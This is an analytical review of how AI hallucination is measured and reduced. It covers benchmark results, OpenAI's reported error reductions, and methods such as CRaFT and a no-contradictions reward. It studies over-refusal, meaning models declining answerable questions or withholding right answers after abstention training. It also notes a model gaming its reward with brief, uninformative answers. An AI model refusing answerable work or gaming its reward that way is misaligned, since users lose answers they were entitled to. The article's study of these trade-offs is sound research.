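In October 2026, the company released a new version without the questions that had become too easy. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that net scores on public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. That is reassuring, because models that had memorised the public questions would do better on them.

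At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers. The remaining figures follow from the formulas. For Gemini, substituting W = h(100 − C) into the net score, with the hallucination rate h written as a fraction, gives

$$C=\frac{\text{net score}+100h}{1+h}=\frac{54+11}{1.11}\approx 59$$

| Per hundred questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Net score | Hallucination rate |
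|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11% |

A model can avoid a wrong answer by knowing the right one or by abstaining. Out of every 100 questions, Claude avoided a wrong answer on 78 and knew the answer to 68 of those. Gemini avoided a wrong answer on about 95, but it left more than a third of those unanswered or only partly answered. Gemini therefore knew fewer of the answers than Claude, and its much lower hallucination rate comes from answering less. (Gemini's row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

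Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Per hundred questions, Claude attempted about 27 more than Gemini and got 9 more right and 17 more wrong. Claude would score higher if the penalty were less than about half a point, but Gemini scores higher at the one-point penalty that Artificial Analysis uses.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model learns something. Suppose Claude learned the answers to the ten questions it did not fully answer. It would have 78 right answers and still have 22 wrong ones. Its net score would improve from 46 to 56, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%, because all its remaining failures would be wrong answers.

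Low rates also don't require a strong model. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters judging by its name, with the lowest rate on the older questions, 1%. On the new questions, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. It is not among the three models with the highest net scores, so its net score is at most 46, and it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

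### OpenAI's figures for its own models

Developers also publish their own comparisons. OpenAI's recent ones use different units, so the reductions are hard to compare.

| Model and date in 2026 | Compared with | Reported change | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on prompts about areas such as medicine, law and finance | Nothing about training |
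| GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | 62% and 68% fewer answers with a factual error on financial, medical and legal prompts | Better use of sources found |
| GPT-6 Sol, September | Its predecessor | About half as many mistakes in conversations where users had flagged errors | Methods similar to GPT-6 Astra's |
| GPT-6 Luna, 29 October | Its 7 October version | More factual errors on all six measures | None given for the errors |

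The May figures come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced ChatGPT's new default model. Inaccurate claims fell less, by 37.3%, on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI ran both tests itself. In the same announcement, OpenAI describes the new model's answers as "tighter and more to-the-point" and promises that the model will better judge when to search the web.

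Shorter answers alone could account for some of that 52.5% reduction. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether the figure compares the number of false claims or their share of all claims. Suppose it compares numbers, and the new answers contain 20% fewer claims. If the old answers had 100 claims, 10 of them false, the new ones would have 80, with an average of 4.75 false. The share of false claims would fall from 10% to about 5.9%, a reduction of 41%. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI also published the number of correct claims per answer, which lets readers separate the effect of shorter answers from that of better accuracy, but it didn't include this number in the GPT-5.5 Instant announcement.

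The 52.5% reduction in May and the further 62% reduction in August can't be combined to show that GPT-5.6 Luna makes 82% fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant. The May figure counts false claims, while the August figure counts answers with at least one error. OpenAI also warned in an August system card that results from different cards are generally not directly comparable, because its tests and graders change.

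The September results continue the trend. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that the new models' answers are also slightly shorter. OpenAI has kept the user-flagged conversations as a test for later models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, which is described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026). These conversations are useful because they contain errors that mattered to real users. But an earlier model is known to have failed in them, so a new model may look better on them than it would in ordinary use.

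OpenAI's announcements contain very little about the training behind these gains. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* attributes the models' performance to "similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra", which doesn't identify any remedy. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of OpenAI's improvement comes from rewarding abstention, from better search or from more knowledge in the model itself. OpenAI is more open about its aims. As Kalai and colleagues point out, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says that expressing uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Researchers at Meta, Xiaomi and Baidu have published their reward formulas, but their experiments used much smaller models.

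Shorter answers are not always more accurate, as the October update to GPT-6 Luna shows. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the model to give shorter, less flattering answers. On HealthBench, the average answer shrank by about 12%, from 3,361 characters to 2,970, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2. The model's factual error rates rose on all six of OpenAI's measures, although they stayed below those of GPT-5.6 Luna.

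A shorter answer normally has fewer chances to contain an error, so a rise in errors on every measure suggests that the claims became less accurate. Shortening the answers didn't prevent the extra errors, but it may not have caused them either, because OpenAI also changed the tone and may have changed other things.

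## How much usefulness do the remedies cost?

A remedy that makes false statements rarer can still make a model less useful. The model may withhold answers it would have got right, or leave true information out of a long answer. Further training can also weaken unrelated skills such as programming, and users may dislike the new answers even if they are more accurate.

Researchers measure each kind of lost usefulness separately. They count the answerable questions that a model declines, and for long answers they count true claims or measure coverage. They repeat tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following to detect lost skills, and they ask people or a language model to rate the answers. A remedy can do well on one measure and badly on another. Rewards for grounding alone, for example, raised the share of fully grounded answers but lowered coverage and creative writing scores.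 Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* that on one HalluLens test, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted but declined 56.77% of the answerable ones.

### Why relabelling causes over-refusal

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an earlier experiment in which relabelling the questions a model got wrong, as R-Tuning does, reduced its right answers by more than a third on two question sets. The share of right answers fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions.

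Zhu and colleagues blame two kinds of conflict in the training labels. One arises when the model represents two questions in almost the same way internally but answers only one correctly. Suppose it correctly names the capital of Toledo District in Belize but gets the capital of neighbouring Stann Creek District wrong. It is then trained to answer the first question and say "I don't know" to the second, and it may end up declining both. The researchers found many such pairs, even when they counted only those whose representations had a similarity above 0.97 out of 1.

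The other conflict, which Wei, Yang and colleagues suspected, is that labels go out of date during training. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions that it already answered well. Among MMLU questions for which the model had originally given the right option a probability below 50%, that probability rose for 69%. On TriviaQA, only 12% of the comparable questions improved. The 69% overstates how many labels had become wrong, because a higher probability doesn't always change the answer.

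Their method, CRaFT, removes the questions most likely to cause these conflicts:

1. For each training question, the researchers measure how likely the model is to answer correctly and how certain it is of its answer, right or wrong.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on questions it already answers well, then measure again.
3. They discard questions that the model usually got wrong but the copy did not get worse at.
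4. Among the remaining questions, they keep the answers to those the model gets right with the most certainty. They assign "I don't know" to those it gets wrong with the least certainty, and fine-tune the original model on both groups.

Certainty helps because it changes gradually between similar questions, whereas correctness can switch between right and wrong. The table gives right and wrong answers per hundred questions, and nearly all the rest are abstentions. MMLU and TriviaQA resembled the training questions, while ARC (school science) and Natural Questions did not.

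| Model and test | Original: right / wrong | Simple relabelling: right / wrong | CRaFT: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC | 53.9 / 46.0 | 55.8 / 38.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 15.8 / 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
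| Llama 3 8B, ARC | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

Models trained with CRaFT gave fewer wrong answers than models trained with simple relabelling in seven of the eight comparisons, but they also gave fewer right ones in seven. On MMLU, Llama 3 withheld about 23 more answers per hundred questions with CRaFT than with relabelling, and judging by the totals, nearly half of them would have been right. Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a cure for over-refusal, but models trained with it usually withheld more right answers than those trained with the method it was meant to improve on.

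They report an improvement because of how their score weighs right answers against wrong ones. It simplifies to

$$C-W\cdot\frac{C_0}{W_0}$$

where C and W are the shares of right and wrong answers after training, and $C_0$ and $W_0$ are the shares before. Llama 3 originally gave about two right answers for every wrong one on MMLU, so each wrong answer costs two points and CRaFT leads by 34.0 to 20.4. With a penalty of one point, its lead would be only 43.7 to 42.3. On Natural Questions, where the same model was more often wrong than right, an error costs just 0.7 points. The penalty depends on how accurate the model was to begin with, and has nothing to do with how much harm an error would do.

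Some correct answers are lost to errors rather than refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, without relabelling, cut Llama 3's correct answers from 66.8% to 55.0% and raised its wrong answers from 33.2% to 38.1%.

Over-refusal also affects later methods. In an example from *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026), models trained in three different ways replied that the passenger capacity of a Singapore Airlines aircraft family was unknown, although the paper classifies the question as one they could have answered.

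### A reward for avoiding contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce false statements without these losses. Their reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between an answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. This is more lenient than the all-or-nothing rule from Peking University and Xiaomi, because it doesn't penalize claims that the documents don't mention.

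An "I don't know" also earns 1, the same as a right answer. By the threshold formula, this reward alone never gives the model a reason to answer unless it is certain. Training therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of every acceptable answer by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same and only the contradicted answers become rarer.

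Suppose the original model answers one question correctly 80% of the time, answers wrongly 15% of the time, and abstains 5% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of right answers to abstentions, the model will be right 94% of the time and abstain 6% of the time. On a harder question, where it was right 4% of the time, wrong 80% and abstained 16%, it will be right 20% of the time and abstain 80%. The model can therefore learn to abstain mainly on questions it used to get wrong, provided it already abstained on them sometimes.

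Short answers still have an advantage under the same arithmetic because they are less likely to contain a contradiction. One test model produced brief, uninformative answers when trained with β = 0.001, but not with β = 0.003. The right setting probably depends on the model, since the main 8B model did not have this problem at 0.001.

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on real user requests that called for facts. They collected web pages for each request in advance, and a larger Qwen model checked each whole answer against the relevant passages in one step. This check was two to four times faster than VeriScore.

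They compared the method with four alternatives: supervised fine-tuning on the most factual of eight answers, DPO on pairs of similar length, and reinforcement learning with either a language model's quality rating or VeriScore precision as the reward. The table gives average percentages. The last three columns cover three tests of instruction following and chat, two of mathematics and two of programming, and higher is better in each.

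| Model | Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Instructions and chat | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 61.9 | 60.6 | 53.5 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9 | 60.2 | 53.3 | 86.8 | 75.4 |
| | DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 51.9 | 86.5 | 77.3 |
| | Quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 51.7 | 82.9 | 75.1 |
| | VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 85.6 | 75.2 |
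| | No contradictions | 37.5 | 27.6 | 52.3 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 66.2 | 68.7 | 46.8 | 87.0 | 75.6 |
| | VeriScore | 46.9 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 86.7 | 75.4 |
| | No contradictions | 37.7 | 41.9 | 46.7 | 87.3 | 74.8 |

The new reward produced the fewest false statements in both models and barely changed their other skills. Using VeriScore as the reward worked almost as well on long answers from the 8B model, but that model's score on AlpacaEval, a chat test graded by a language model, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the new reward, the score was 53.9.

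However, the researchers stopped training if the score on any of these skill tests fell by more than 10%. Because they used the same tests to choose the final model and to grade it, the good result was partly guaranteed. The VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so the rule evidently did not limit its losses in the same way.

In biographies, the 8B model's claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while its correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were false. That is an excellent result, but most of the model's claims on this task were false to begin with. The paper does not report these counts for subjects the model knows well, where shortening an answer is more likely to remove true claims.

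The next table shows results for the 8B model's short answers, per hundred questions. PopQA asks about well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA consists of hard multiple-choice science questions. For the last column, the prompt required an answer.

| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when required to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 |
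| | After | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 20.6 |
| GPQA | Before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 48.2 |
| | After | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 48.8 |

The paper's abstract reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers, but those figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%. The last column shows that the model had not lost knowledge, because it scored as well as before when it was required to answer. Even the right answers it withheld may have had little value. GPQA has four options per question, so random guesses on the questions it declined would have produced about seven right answers, more than the 4.6 it lost.

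Other kinds of training can interfere with abstention training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to decline both harmful requests and questions they couldn't answer. When safety training came first, general ability and the number of correct answers dropped substantially. The reverse order preserved both. Changing pretraining could be riskier. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told IBM Think that penalising "I don't know" less at that stage might reduce overall performance, because nobody fully understands why pretraining works so well.

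### Why it is easier with a source text

*KuaFu* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger reduction with little apparent loss. It describes a system at Tencent that infers people's interests from what they have clicked, viewed or read, for use in advertising and recommendations. To save computation, the system compresses each item into a few vectors, which a language model reads in place of the text. The compression can lose details, which the model sometimes replaces with invented ones.

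The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. A judge compares each answer with the original, uncompressed text. The reward adds a bonus for completeness and subtracts 0.45 for a fabrication, 0.24 for a wrong date, 0.24 for faulty reasoning and 0.07 for claiming that something is absent when it is there.

On 1,000 test questions, the share of answers with a fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the share with no errors rose from 56% to 90%. About 91.5% of answers were complete, half a percentage point more than before. Wrong claims that something was absent became 1.5 points more common. Human raters found changes of almost the same size, so the result doesn't depend on the automatic judge.

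The small rise in missed items is consistent with the reward. Ignoring the completeness bonus, mentioning a relevant item raises the expected reward only if the model is more than 0.45/(0.45 + 0.07), or about 87%, sure that the item is in the user's history.

Completeness is easier to preserve in this task because the input contains the correct information. A model that stops inventing a brand can name the real one, whereas a model that stops inventing a birthplace in a closed-book biography usually has nothing to replace it with, so it must be vaguer or leave a gap. The judge also has the whole source, so it can detect omissions as well as inventions.

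For the completeness figure, though, the judge considers only the parts of the request that the answer addresses, so an answer that skips a part altogether could still count as complete. Hui and colleagues also don't report whether this stage affected the model's general skills.

### How people rate refusals

People seem to like refusals even less than false answers. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 adults in the United States 18 questions each, with prepared answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each group saw zero, two or four refusals among the 18 answers, and half of the remaining answers were true and half were false. Some groups saw refusals that said only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others saw refusals that also gave a reason, such as conflicting information.

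Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. True answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, while answers scored 1.94 points higher than refusals.

Giving a reason for refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. When refusals were frequent, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Refusing also did not increase trust in the system's other answers, which participants rated no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. People who disliked uncertainty more gave refusing systems lower overall ratings.

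Training a model on user ratings like these would teach it to guess. But the results don't show how people would rate a model that abstains well. The refusals replaced true and false answers equally often, so they didn't make the remaining answers more reliable. Participants also hadn't chosen the questions and lost nothing by believing a false answer.

People who used a cautious system for their own work were more positive. *Learning from AVA* (2026) studied an assistant that answers from World Bank reports and, when the evidence is insufficient, explains why and suggests another query. Most of the 20 users interviewed welcomed this caution for high-stakes work such as drafting policy. Some took an "I don't know" as a sign of a gap in the research. Two saw the caution as a limitation, and one of them said that repeated refusals would make them switch to Google. Another found the wording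 rude. The interviewees may have been unusually satisfied, since 73% of all users came for only one session.

AVA's developers also reduced abstentions without more guessing by expanding its collection of reports. AVA declined 40% to 70% of queries when the collection held about 50 reports, and fewer than 10% after it grew to over 4,000.

Hedging can also make a model less useful. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a model and their reliance on it. This is desirable when the answer is wrong, but it also leads people to rely less on correct answers.

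Language models that act as judges tend to give detailed answers higher scores. In an example from Chen, Asai and colleagues, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1. Training on that judge's ratings made false claims more common. Length also affects results on AlpacaEval, where the original Qwen3-8B won 59.4% of comparisons before a correction for length and 54.7% after it. People's tastes may vary more. One user of AVA praised it as "a person of few words", and another liked its compact summaries and tables.

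### When caution is worth the loss

Ratings don't settle how cautious a model should be, because that depends on what an error costs. Suppose policy A gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones per hundred questions. Policy B gives 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and an abstention is worth nothing, B is better when

$$50-10c>60-40c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 30c>10\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c>\tfrac13$$

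B is therefore better when a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good. In a film quiz, a wrong answer may do almost no harm, so A is better. For a drug dose, B is far better, but people may still be better off asking neither model, because A does more harm than good when c exceeds 1.5 and B does when c exceeds 5.

Abstentions can also inconvenience the user if they have to search elsewhere. If each abstention subtracts a quarter of the value of a right answer, B loses another 10 points, and the break-even value of c doubles to two thirds.

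The same calculation works for the training results above. Training breaks even when the harm of a wrong answer, relative to the value of a right one, equals the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided.

| Change | Right answers lost per hundred | Wrong answers avoided per hundred | Worth it if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A to policy B | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |
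| No-contradictions reward, Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 2.4 | 44.4 | 0.05 |
| No-contradictions reward, Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 4.6 | 21.7 | 0.21 |
| CRaFT, Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 13.5 | 23.5 | 0.57 |
| CRaFT, Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 23.3 | 22.3 | 1.04 |

The table doesn't rank the methods, because the models and questions differ, but it does show that the amount of usefulness lost to caution varies widely. The new reward was worthwhile on PopQA for almost any user, whereas CRaFT on TriviaQA is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

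### Should users set the threshold?

Since stakes vary, a developer could let users choose how confident a model must be before it answers. Qwen3-8B's results suggest that one model could give both cautious answers and best guesses. It abstained often when the prompt allowed it and was as accurate as before when the prompt required an answer. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, said on a company podcast that developers need better rewards and tests to choose a point between always answering and always saying "I don't know".

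Setting a threshold is technically difficult because it must be adjustable by degrees, and these results show only a change between two settings. Stating a threshold in the prompt gave Goren and colleagues little control, and Wang and colleagues' model stopped declining unanswerable questions when it had no explicit instruction to decline. A threshold also requires accurate confidence estimates, which even training for calibration did not reliably produce on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

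Users may also choose badly. Nahar and colleagues' participants preferred false answers to refusals, so many people might pick a low threshold because it feels more helpful. Their choice can also harm others. If a doctor or lawyer accepts more guesses to save time, a patient or client may suffer for it. A developer could set a minimum threshold for such uses that users can raise but not lower. However, users who find the minimum too strict can switch to a model that guesses more.
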